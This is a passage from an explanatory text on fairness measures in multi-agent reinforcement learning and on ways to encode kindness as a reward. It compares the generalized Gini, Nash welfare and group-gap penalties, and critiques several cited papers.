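Efficiency means that a fair solution must be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available solution would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. A measure guarantees this if its score rises whenever one person gains and nobody loses.

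Impartiality means treating equals equally. If all users have the same standing, the score must not depend on who gets which payoff, so (12, 2) and (2, 12) must score the same.

Equity means the Pigou-Dalton principle. If person i has more than person j, moving an amount ε from i to j must raise the score, provided ε is smaller than the gap between them. For example, moving 3 points turns (12, 2) into (9, 5), which must score higher. Moving 7 points gives (5, 9), which must also score higher than (12, 2) even though it reverses the order, because the gap shrinks from 10 to 4.

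*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) had already stated the conditions as properties of the function to maximise, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) still builds on them. The 2026 paper's formal definition of the transfer principle has the two people the wrong way round, so taken literally it favours transfers to the richer one.

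The next table applies the conditions to the measures discussed so far, on the assumption that all payoffs are positive.

| Measure | Efficiency | Impartiality | Equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equality (1 − Gini) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equality × total, rescaled Gini | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equality × total, plain Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Yes | Only for two people |
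| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The total fails on equity because a transfer leaves it unchanged. Maximising the minimum, known as maximin, fails on efficiency because gains to anyone but the worst-off person do not raise the minimum. Weng notes that maximin also fails on equity. This is true in groups of three or more, because a transfer between two people who are both above the minimum does not change it. With two people, any transfer from the richer to the poorer raises the minimum.

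Leximin, a stricter version of maximin, fixes both faults. It compares the worst-off people first and, if they are equally well off, the second worst-off, and so on. But it allows no trade-offs. As Weng points out, leximin ranks an allocation in which everyone gets 1 above one in which a single person gets 0 and everyone else gets 100.

The three conditions do not determine how much total payoff to give up for equality. They rank (6, 6) above (2, 2) and (7, 7) above (12, 2), but they do not rank (6, 6) against (12, 2), because moving from one to the other is neither a pure transfer nor a gain for everyone. The designer has to make that tradeoff by choosing a measure and its settings.

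### The generalized Gini and the power means

Assigning fixed weights to particular people is a poor way to make that decision. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) imagine a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. When the engineers give those locations more weight in the reward, the agent starts to neglect others.

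The generalized Gini welfare function, which Siddique and colleagues take from Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, attaches the weights to positions instead. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and computes

w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + … + wₙ × highest

The weights are positive, add up to 1 and get smaller at each step. If the agent neglects a location, that location moves to the front of the order and gets the largest weight. The function meets the three conditions because positive weights mean that any gain raises the score, sorting removes any dependence on names, and decreasing weights mean that a point adds more to the score when it goes to someone with less.

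The designer controls the trade-off through the weights. Equal weights give the average payoff, which leads to the same choices as the total. As the first weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, the function approaches maximin. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, it approaches leximin. Some of the conditions can fail in these limiting cases.

For two people, the ranking of allocations depends only on w, the weight of the worse-off person. The allocation (12, 2) scores 12 − 10w and (6, 6) scores 6, so (6, 6) ranks higher if w is above 0.6. In Weng's example, the ranking agrees with leximin only if the worst-off person's weight exceeds 0.99.

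The function also works with negative payoffs because it involves no division, and adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to every score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with weights 2/3 and 1/3, mutual cooperation scores 3 and every other outcome scores 2. Subtracting 3 from every payoff, which broke the equality reward, changes these scores to 0 and −1 but preserves their order.

The power means are another family with an adjustable trade-off:

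((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product, which is the usual form of Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The Pigou-Dalton principle holds for every p below 1. (Fan and colleagues print the division by n outside the outer bracket. For a fixed p and a fixed group this leaves the ranking as it is, but the formula approaches the geometric mean only with the division inside.)

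The power mean of (12, 2) is 7 at p = 1, about 5.95 at p = 1/2, 4.90 in the limit as p approaches 0, and 3.43 at p = −1. The power mean of (6, 6) is 6 for every p. An agent would therefore choose the equal split for any p up to about one half, and the unequal split for larger p.

Fan and colleagues prefer Nash welfare because it is a compromise between the average and the minimum, and because its ranking doesn't depend on the units used for each person's payoff. Suppose the designer measures the second person's payoff in units ten times smaller, so that (12, 2) becomes (12, 20) and (6, 6) becomes (6, 60). The products rise from 24 and 36 to 240 and 360, so the second allocation still ranks higher. The minimum and equality both favoured the second allocation before the change, but now favour the first (the minimums are 12 and 6). If two companies measured their delivery robots' delays in different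 units, the product would give the same ranking whatever units they used.

However, Nash welfare works only when all payoffs are positive. If one person gets nothing, the product is zero whatever the other gets, so (12, 0) and (0, 0) tie. Two negative payoffs give a positive product, so (−3, −3) would score higher than (2, 2).

### Fairness as proportional claims

Impartiality and equity together imply that an equal split of a given total is best, because a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one improves any unequal split. This assumes, as Siddique and colleagues state, that all users count as equals. An equal split is unfair when users differ in a relevant way, as they often do.

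The philosopher John Broome argues that people can have claims to a good, which are duties owed to them in particular, and that fairness requires satisfying these claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate this theory with a debtor, Romeo, who owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, since Romeo has promised to repay both, but they differ in amount. Intuitively, the fair division is 10 for Abram and 30 for Benvolio, so that each gets half what he is owed.

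Every measure that meets the impartiality and equity conditions instead ranks an equal split of 20 each higher. The product of the two amounts is 400 for the equal split and 300 for the proportional one, and the generalized Gini with weights 2/3 and 1/3 is 20 and 16.67 respectively. Under the equal split, Abram would get all his money back and Benvolio would get a third of his.

An obvious correction is to divide each payoff by the person's claim before applying the formula. The proportional division then gives each person 0.5, and the equal division gives Abram 1 and Benvolio 0.33. The equality measure and the minimum now favour the proportional division. The generalized Gini with weights 2/3 and 1/3 still favours the equal division, by 0.56 to 0.5, because the same money satisfies a larger fraction of Abram's smaller claim. It would favour the proportional division only if the weight on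 the less satisfied person were above 3/4. Dividing one person's payoffs by a constant never changes the Nash welfare ranking, so the designer has to build the claims into the exponents instead. Benvolio's claim is three times as large as Abram's, so the formula becomes Abram's payoff times the cube of Benvolio's, which gives 270,000 for the proportional division and 160,000 for the equal one.

Broome's theory has its own version of levelling down. Since it only compares how people fare, Romeo would be just as fair if he paid out 5 and 15 and kept the rest. Christian Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that candidates with equal claims receive perfect fairness if all get the same, even if that is nothing. Broome thinks people ought to get what they have a claim to, but treats this as a separate requirement from fairness. Wintein and Heilmann include this requirement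 in fairness. Their rule first satisfies claims as fully as possible, without giving anyone more than they are owed, and then keeps to the proportions as far as that allows. Under this rule, 10 and 30 is fairer than 5 and 15.

Claims can also differ in strength. In another of their examples, Anna has worked one day a week and Beta three on a joint project worth 20. Neither is owed the full 20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong, so the fair shares are 5 and 15. An agent could not work out these shares from the payoffs without also knowing how much each person worked.

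The same goes for desert and need. Temkin explains in *Illuminating Egalitarianism* that egalitarians of his kind do not object when one person is worse off because of a responsible choice, such as a life of leisure. The allocation (12, 2) could come from one person working while the other rested, or from one robbing the other, and each of the six measures gives both cases the same score. Need is easier to include if the payoffs measure well-being, because a meal helps a hungry person more than someone who has just eaten. If the payoffs count meals, an equal split gets a perfect score no matter who is hungry.

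In the corridor where two companies' delivery robots meet, one robot might carry blood for an operation and the other office post. If the payoff is delay in seconds, the equality reward is highest when both wait equally long. For the blood to go first, the designer has to decide before training how much more its delay should count, and the robots need a way to signal to each other what they are carrying.

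## Training an agent to maximise a fairness measure

The measures in the previous section score a finished allocation, but a reinforcement learner distributes payoffs over hundreds or thousands of steps, often partly by chance. To train an agent on a fairness measure, the designer has to decide over what period to add up the payoffs. The designer also has to decide whether to judge what users get in each run or what they can expect on average. Researchers disagree about this, and the choice changes what a trained agent does.

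### Why fairness cannot be scored step by step

Suppose an agent serves two users and can give 1 point to one of them at each step. If it takes turns, both have 5 points after ten steps, and the equality measure for those totals is 1, its maximum. Measured at each step separately, however, equality is 0, because one user gets the point and the other gets nothing. An agent rewarded for equality at each step would therefore get no reward for taking turns. If it could instead give both users 0.1 points at each step, it would get a reward of 1 every time, but each user would end up with 1 point instead of 5.

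The total does not have this problem, because the totals for the ten steps add up to the total for the whole run. Equality, the minimum, Nash welfare and the generalized Gini do not add up in this way.

One remedy is to give the agent the whole score at the end of an episode (one complete run of the task), but the agent can then hardly tell which of its thousands of actions helped. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a better one. They keep a running total for each user and reward each step with the change in the welfare of those totals. Suppose the generalized Gini weights are 2/3 for the lower total and 1/3 for the higher. The first point raises welfare from 0 to 1/3. Giving the next point to the other user, who is behind, raises it to 1, so that step earns 2/3, twice as much as the first. The rewards for ten steps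 of turn-taking add up to 5, the welfare of the final totals, while giving both users 0.1 at each step earns only 1.

An agent that maximises a fairness measure has to know how much each user has already received. In their 2026 paper on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues imagine that one user has 10 points and the other has none, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, an agent that looks only at the new payoffs scores them 2 and 5 and picks (5, 5). But the final totals would be (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so adding (0, 10) is fairer. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household, which should take into account whose favourite it bought in previous weeks.

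Discounting makes the order of turns matter. If two users alternate forever and γ is 0.9, the discounted return is 5.26 for the user who goes first and 4.74 for the other, which gives an equality score of 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the score is 0.995. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues proved that when the aim is a fair long-run average, the loss from training on discounted rewards disappears as γ approaches 1. In a traffic simulation, they got very similar results with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999.

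The length of an episode also matters. If an episode lasts ten years, one user can get everything for the first five years and the other everything for the last five, and the equality score is still perfect. A designer who finds this unacceptable has to use shorter episodes or limit how long anyone can wait.

### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose an agent can either toss a coin to decide which of two users gets 10 points and which gets none, or give each user 4 points. The designer wants to maximise the minimum payoff.

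| Policy | Expected payoffs | Minimum of the expected payoffs | Expected minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Certain payment | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss wins if the designer averages each user's payoffs and then takes the minimum, a standard called the welfare of expected payoffs. The certain payment wins if the designer takes the minimum in each run and then averages, which gives expected welfare. The two standards also disagree under the generalized Gini with weights 2/3 and 1/3, where the coin toss scores 5 by the first standard and 3.33 by the second, and the certain payment scores 4 by both. They always agree when welfare is the total of the users' payoffs.

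Suppose an indivisible good must go to A or B, who have equal claims to it. Any impartial measure gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so expected welfare is the same whether A gets the good outright or a coin decides. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer, because it gives B a chance. The welfare of expected payoffs is higher with the coin, since any measure that favours equality scores (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0). However, it is also the same for a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as for a certain (5, 5), although the toss always leaves one person with nothing.

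Another problem with maximising the welfare of expected payoffs is that, once the coin has landed in A's favour, the agent has a reason to toss it again, because a new toss is still better by that standard than giving the good to A. Siddique and colleagues describe a related problem in their 2020 paper. A policy that is optimal from the start of an episode may no longer be optimal from a state the agent reaches later, so the agent can have a reason to abandon its plan.

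Which standard is appropriate depends partly on whether the same people come back. If two users meet the agent every day, a daily coin toss gives each of them about 500 points over 100 days. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) considers such a case, in which people care about their total over many episodes. But a patient who visits a hospital only once can't be compensated on a later visit. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average.

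The choice also determines whether the agent needs a memory. In a two-user version of an example by Fan and colleagues, one user, picked at random, gets 1 point, and the agent then gives 1 point to either user. An agent that remembers who got the first point gives the second to the other user, so both end up with 1. Without a memory, the agent can only guess. Half the time one user gets 2 and the other 0, so the expected Nash welfare is 0.5 instead of 1. If the agent guesses at random, each user's expected payoff is still 1, so the welfare of expected payoffs is the same with or without memory.

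Both results generalise. Fan and colleagues show that with n users, an agent without memory can be limited to 1/n of the expected Nash welfare possible with memory. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that when the objective is the welfare of expected payoffs, a policy without memory can always do as well as any other if it is allowed to randomise.

Papers differ on which standard they use. Mandal and Gan use the welfare of expected payoffs, as does the 2020 paper, although one of its three algorithms maximises expected welfare as an approximation. In the paper on inference-time alignment, Siddique and colleagues disagree with Fan and colleagues, arguing that only the welfare of expected payoffs properly guarantees fair treatment. But the step rewards Siddique and colleagues use add up to the welfare of a single run, so training on them maximises expected welfare. The two standards are equivalent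 when chance plays no part, but in the coin-toss example their training method would favour the certain payment, while their stated objective would favour the toss.

### Learning with the generalized Gini

The 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues introduced the problem of learning a policy that treats several users fairly, and it adapted three standard algorithms to the generalized Gini. One of them is deep Q-learning (DQN), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. In the fair version, the network estimates a separate return for each user. An update has three steps:

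1. The agent acts and observes every user's payoff and the new state.
2. For each action it could take next, it adds the observed payoffs to the discounted estimates of later ones and computes the generalized Gini of the result.
3. It selects the action with the highest score and moves its old estimates, user by user, towards the payoffs that this action promises.

The network has to store a separate number for each user because the Gini scores of different steps do not add up.

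Siddique and colleagues' other two algorithms are fair versions of two common policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update). Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises the objective. The fair versions estimate each user's expected return and apply the generalized Gini weights to changes in it. If user A expects 12 and user B expects 2, a one-point increase in B's return counts for 2/3 and a one-point increase in A's counts for 1/3.

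In the experiments, each weight was half the one before it. With two users, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. With 16 users, the worst-off user gets about half of the total weight and the best-off user gets 1/32,768 as much as the worst-off, so maximising the measure is close to maximising the minimum.

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulations. In the first, the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, for ten simulated years. It can, for example, introduce otters or prevent poaching. In the second, it controls the traffic lights at a junction and tries to keep waiting times short on all four approach roads. The third simulates a data centre in which 16 computers share bandwidth.

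In all three simulations, the fair versions had higher generalized Gini scores than the ordinary ones and distributed payoffs more evenly. The ordinary versions produced higher combined densities of otters and abalone, but a much larger gap between the species. At the junction, average waits were longer with the fair agents, a drawback that Siddique and colleagues call "limited". Fair PPO did best there. Fair DQN did well with the two species but worse at the junction, possibly because it cannot learn to randomise.

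### Learning with Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues adapted ordinary Q-learning to Nash welfare. For every state and action, their table stores an estimated future return for each user. The agent also keeps a running total of what each user has received. To choose an action, it adds each user's estimated return to that user's running total and picks the action whose sums give the highest Nash welfare. It then updates the table much as the fair version of DQN does. The agent uses the running totals to choose actions but not to update the table, so the table does not need a separate row for every possible history.

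Every user starts with nothing, which makes Nash welfare zero, so the experimenters added a small constant to each payoff before taking logarithms.

The paper's proof that the table always settles on fixed values includes a step that does not hold in general. The step requires nearly identical tables to produce nearly identical updates. But if the estimates are (10, 1) for one action and (1, 10) for another, their Nash welfare is equal, and a tiny change in either estimate can switch the update from one pair to the other. In the experiments the agent still learned good policies, though more slowly with more users.

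One experiment used a taxi that can carry one passenger at a time on several routes. Each completed trip earned a point for that route's users. Fan and colleagues compared an agent that maximised Nash welfare with one that maximised a weighted sum of the payoffs, using the weights that gave the best Nash welfare. The weighted-sum agent completed the most trips but concentrated on the shortest routes, and no set of weights led it to serve every route. The Nash agent had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total payoff. A simple schedule that switched routes every 227 steps did almost as well, but the experimenters had to search for that interval.

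In the other experiment, agents collected gold, gems and swords, each representing a different user's payoff. The weighted-sum agent neglected swords. When the experimenters raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected a similar mix in both cases, as expected, because the Nash measure ranks outcomes the same way whatever units each user's payoff is measured in.

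### The cost in computation and experience

Fan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. In their proof, an agent receives one item at each step and must give it to one of several people who value it differently. Solving this task would also solve the problem of dividing indivisible goods, which is known to be hard. The result does not apply to the Nash welfare of expected payoffs, which an algorithm can maximise efficiently when it knows how the environment works.

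Mandal and Gan study how much an agent loses while it learns how the environment works. They measure this by regret, the gap between the scores of the best fair policy and the agent's current policy, added up over all episodes. Their algorithm records how often each action leads to each state and finds the models of the environment that fit these records. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable of these models and follows the policy that would be fairest if that model were true. If the model is too optimistic, the new data correct it.

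With n users, H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, they prove that regret grows no faster than

H² S √(AT) for the minimum and the generalized Gini

n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT) for Nash welfare

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Because of the square root of T, the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The bound for Nash welfare also grows exponentially with the number of users, and Mandal and Gan prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth.

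As a share of the highest possible score, the bound for Nash welfare is only n times the bound for the minimum payoff. The absolute bound is large because Nash welfare here is the product of the n users' payoffs. If each user can get up to H points, the product can reach Hⁿ, so even a small relative error can be large in absolute terms.

The generalized Gini is harder to compute with because, to choose its next policy, the algorithm has to allow for every order in which the users could rank from worst to best off. Ten users have more than 3.6 million such orders. Mandal and Gan prefer Nash welfare because it is the only measure that satisfies their four conditions. The generalized Gini fails the one requiring a ranking to depend only on the ratios between each user's payoffs. Mandal and Gan also prove that the best Nash policy gives every user at least 1/n of what that user would get under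 the policy that maximises the minimum. Their results are purely theoretical.

### A penalty on the gap between groups

All these methods aim at fairness between individuals. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, aim instead at fairness between groups, such as people with and without a disability. Their method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the objective of ordinary PPO. In its main form, the penalty is proportional to

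α × (gap in average past returns) + β × (gap in average expected returns)

The designer chooses α and β, and with both at zero the method is ordinary PPO.

The gap between group averages does not measure inequality within each group. If two disabled people get 10 and 0 and two non-disabled people get 5 each, the gap is zero. The penalty is also lowest whenever the averages match, even if both groups are badly off.

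The formula as printed also has a technical weakness. The gap in past returns is a fixed number once an episode is over, so subtracting it gives the learning algorithm no information about which way to change the policy. The other gap depends on the network's predictions, and the algorithm can shrink it by changing those predictions without changing how the agent treats anyone.

La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital with 300 patients a day, some of whom need help moving around. Three learning agents choose a ward for each patient, assign escorts, and move doctors between wards. The comparison includes FEN and SOTO, two earlier methods that combine selfish and fair policies.

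| Method | Gap between groups | Patients treated per day | Sent to the best ward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.5, β = 0.25) | 5.31 | 68.69 | 3.8% |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.5) | 6.62 | 105.84 | 6.0% |
| PPO | 6.83 | 105.92 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO (α = 0.25, β = 0.25) | 6.98 | 105.74 | 6.0% |
| SOTO | 9.10 | 240.03 | 27.6% |
| FEN | 11.76 | 223.17 | 19.7% |

The fairest version narrowed the gap by 22% compared with PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. It is doubtful that the penalty caused this drop, because another table in the same paper reports only 63.85 patients a day for ordinary PPO. The two other versions of Fair-PPO barely differ from PPO, and one has a slightly larger gap. SOTO treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest version. A narrower gap does not show that the patients who needed help were better off, and most people would rather be treated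 in the hospital with the wider gap.

In the other test, agents grow and eat berries, and half of them can move only every second turn. Some settings of Fair-PPO reduced the gap between slow and fast agents by making agents ripen bushes for others more often. FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate so many berries that the supply ran out, and average rewards fell far below those of the other methods.

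### Changing the trade-off after training

The methods described so far fix the trade-off before training begins, so a designer who later wants different weights has to retrain the agent. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid retraining.

In the paper on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train one network that takes the welfare weights as an input. They vary the weights at random during training so that a user can choose them afterwards. The basic version learns the generalized Gini for each set of weights, a second adds the running totals to the state, and a third also randomises its actions.

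They tested these versions on the otters and abalone, gathering resources in a grid, and advertising seven products in an online shop. The last version had the highest generalized Gini scores. They measured efficiency by hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better combinations of payoffs. The basic version scored 1% to 6% below Envelope, the method it builds on. The last version scored 24% above Envelope with the two species, 39% above it in the grid and about the same in the shop. They used only five runs per method, and several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

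Siddique and colleagues' inference-time alignment method leaves the original agent unchanged. They let an agent trained on total reward act for a while, with some random moves, and label each step with the change in welfare it caused. A second network learns from these data to give each action a fairness score, which predicts how much the action will add to welfare. When the agent is in use, the method multiplies the probability of each action by e^(λ × fairness score), where λ sets the strength of the correction, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent would choose wheat with probability 0.8 and berries with probability 0.2, and their fairness scores are −1 and 1. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.65.

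In one test, an agent harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds, and fairness means a balanced harvest. The table compares ordinary agents, corrected agents, and agents trained on the generalized Gini from the start.

| Agent | Total reward | Reward from the worst crop | Reward from the best crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, ordinary | 700.3 | 0.01 | 700.2 |
| PPO, corrected | 804.1 | 0.03 | 723.5 |
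| PPO, trained on generalized Gini | 483.1 | 52.1 | 203.5 |
| A2C, ordinary | 599.8 | 0.01 | 599.6 |
| A2C, corrected | 695.0 | 0.02 | 625.2 |
| A2C, trained on generalized Gini | 613.5 | 0.00 | 613.3 |

Training PPO on the generalized Gini reduced the total reward by 31% but made the harvest much more balanced. The correction raised the total by 15%, which shows that the ordinary agent had not found the best policy for its own objective. Siddique and colleagues describe the corrected agents as both fair and efficient. That overstates their fairness, since 90% of the corrected PPO agent's reward still came from one crop and the worst crop gave almost nothing. With A2C, even training on the generalized Gini from the start had no visible effect on fairness. The correction worked better with the otters and abalone, where corrected agents produced the most even populations of any method.

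### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used a fairness objective to design taxes. In its simulated economy, workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Each worker is a reinforcement learner whose reward rises with its money and falls with its effort.

Another learning agent, the planner, acts as the government. It sets a tax rate for each of several fixed income brackets, and the same rates apply to everyone. The simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe public facts such as incomes and resources, but not the workers' skills or how much they dislike effort.

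This creates two levels of learning. At the inner level, the workers learn how to earn and trade under the current taxes. At the outer level, the planner learns which taxes lead to the best outcome once the workers have responded. Training both at once is unstable because every change in tax changes the workers' rewards, so what they have learned may no longer be rewarded. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by introducing the task in stages and rewarding the agents for varied behaviour.

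The planner's objective is equality times productivity, where productivity is the workers' total money. Equality is 1 minus the rescaled Gini coefficient, so the richest person's money has a weight of zero, as the previous section showed. In the main experiments, which had four workers, the planner therefore gained from the richest worker's money only through the tax paid to the others. This may help explain why it set a higher top tax rate and larger net subsidies for low incomes than the other systems in the comparison.

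Compared with a free market without taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so their product was about 31% higher (1.47 × 0.89). The product was also 16% higher than under a tax based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which sets rates using the income distribution and how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes.

The comparison gives the planner an advantage, because it learned by trial and error in the same simulated economy, and on the same objective, used to test it. The Saez formula comes from a tradition that considers a single tax period and maximises a sum of people's utilities. But the simulated workers could plan across periods, and they learned to pay less tax by shifting income from one period to another. The planner's taxes performed well despite this tax avoidance.

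The bigger limitation is that the workers are modelled as caring only about money and effort, in proportions the researchers chose, and they have no families, cannot emigrate and do not vote. A different assumption about how much people dislike effort could change both the best tax rates and the 11% loss. Zheng and colleagues do not endorse the particular tax rates the planner learned.

People also played a version of the game under these taxes, earning real money on Amazon's crowdwork platform. The planner's taxes did about as well as the Saez tax on equality and productivity, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. They did better on another measure, a sum that gives more weight to people with lower incomes.

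## Writing kindness and other virtues as rewards or loss terms

There are several established measures of fairness but no standard measure of kindness. Researchers have encoded kindness as a bonus for kind acts, as a weight on other people's payoffs, and as a reward for expanding what others can do, but each version fails in a different way. Another approach is to describe how a virtuous agent would behave and penalise the learner for deviating from that description.

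### A bonus for kind acts

The simplest method is to list kind acts and reward the agent for each one, as Tennant and colleagues did with their bonus for cooperating. The agent gets its bonus even when the act does harm, as when the delivery robot blocks a doorway while giving way. It also gains by repeating the act too often. A care robot with a bonus for every meal it serves would get the most reward by serving meals all day, even to patients who have just eaten.

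The designer can add exceptions, but each exception needs its own number. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone's penalty for a one-minute delay should be −10 and not −50. They cite papers on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1,000. They also cite a study in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward for a grid of 16 squares.

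Rigley and colleagues take reward values from mathematical models that specialists already use. In one test, a drone had to cross a game reserve without scaring the animals away, and its reward came from a standard model of predator and prey populations. They report that such rewards outperformed the ones they had set by hand. They still had to pick some numbers themselves, such as the reward of 50 for reaching the destination. Specialists also have no accepted model of kindness that a designer could use.

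### A weight on other people's payoffs

A prosocial reward adds part of the other player's payoff to the agent's own:

m + k × o

The reward is m + k × o, where m is the agent's payoff and o is the other player's. With k = 0 the agent is selfish, and with k = 1 the reward is utilitarian. The agent will give up c points to provide b points whenever k × b is greater than c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and provides the other player with 2, so for any k above one half, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does.

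A second version comes from social psychology, where a person's social value orientation is their tendency to divide resources in a certain way between themselves and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) turns this into a reward by treating each division as an angle:

reward angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle, and its total reward is

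own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|

where w sets how much the target matters. The table applies both formulas to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with k = 0.6, w = 2 and angles in radians.

| Moves | Payoffs (agent, other) | Prosocial | Target 45° | Target 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.43 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 1, 4 | 3.4 | −0.08 | 0.51 |
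| Agent defects, other cooperates | 4, 1 | 4.6 | 2.92 | 1.35 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.43 |

An agent with a target of 45° does best by matching the other player's move, much like an agent with the equality reward. An agent with a target of 90° should always cooperate, as should one with the prosocial reward.

An agent can reach a 90° target, which looks like pure altruism, without helping anyone, because the angle depends only on the proportions of the two players' payoffs. If both players have 3 points, the agent can reach its target by throwing its own 3 points away, and this would raise its total reward if w is above about 3.8. The prosocial formula does not have this fault, because the agent gains only when its own payoff or the other player's goes up.

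A designer can give each agent in a group a different target. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents in these mixed groups learned meaningfully different policies in several kinds of social dilemma. In some cases, agents that learned to respond to this variety also coped better with unfamiliar situations.

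Both formulas require the other player's payoff, which the designer usually has to guess outside a game. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer people's goals from their behaviour, but it requires expert demonstrations, and different goals often fit the same behaviour. A wrong guess can make a prosocial agent harmful. Suppose k = 1 and the agent can give up 1 point to do something that it believes gives another person 2 points but actually takes 2 away. The agent will keep giving up points to harm that person, and a higher k would make it willing to give up more.

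### A reward for widening what others can do

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a helper for increasing the number of situations that another agent, called the leader, can reach, so the helper doesn't have to guess what the leader wants. They argue that more options are useful for most goals, and they cite a mathematical result that, under certain conditions, optimal agents with most possible goals prefer to keep more options open. The result does not guarantee that any particular leader will.

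They measure the leader's options in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. Entropy is zero if the outcome is certain, and it is highest if many outcomes are equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move.

If the leader is equally likely to move in any of four directions, its immediate choice is log 4, or 1.39. If walls block two of the directions, its immediate choice falls to log 2, or 0.69.

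In the first test, a door separates the leader from an apple, and only the helper can open it, by standing on a switch. The helper learned to do this when its horizon n was long and it gave enough weight to future rewards. In the second test, the apple lies in a dead end that the leader can reach without help. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few options. With a long horizon and enough weight on future rewards, the helper left the entrance clear. The designer therefore has to tune the horizon, which requires knowing what helping looks like in that environment.

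The larger tests used immediate choice, which takes less computation. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as an agent trained on the leader's own reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the helpers got feedback at every step, not only when a pursuer caught the leader. In both tests, however, the program computed the helpers' reward directly from the leader's policy, which a helper in the real world would have to estimate from what it observes.

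Another flaw of immediate choice is that, by definition, it is low when the leader clearly prefers one move. For example, if a leader next to an apple takes it with probability 0.97 and makes each of three other moves with probability 0.01, its immediate choice is only 0.17. The helper can therefore get a higher reward by keeping the leader away from what the leader wants.

More options can also be unwelcome or dangerous. If a writer locked a phone in a drawer to finish a chapter, a helper with this reward would unlock the drawer. It would also open the front door for a burglar, because that gives the burglar more options.

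### A virtue as a loss term

Affinity-based reinforcement learning keeps the ordinary reward and adds a penalty. The designer describes how often a virtuous agent would take each action, and training maximises

expected return − λL

The loss L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the described ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, compare the description to a role model. (They also print an earlier version of the loss without the square, which would always be zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.)

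Suppose an official can refuse a bribe for a reward of 1 or accept it for a reward of 3. The virtuous description is to refuse with probability 0.9. If p is the agent's own probability of refusing, its expected reward is 3 − 2p. Both actions differ from the description by the same amount, so L = (p − 0.9)², and the objective is

3 − 2p − λ(p − 0.9)²

This is highest at p = 0.9 − 1/λ, or at p = 0 if that number is negative.

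| λ | Probability of refusing |
| --- | --- |
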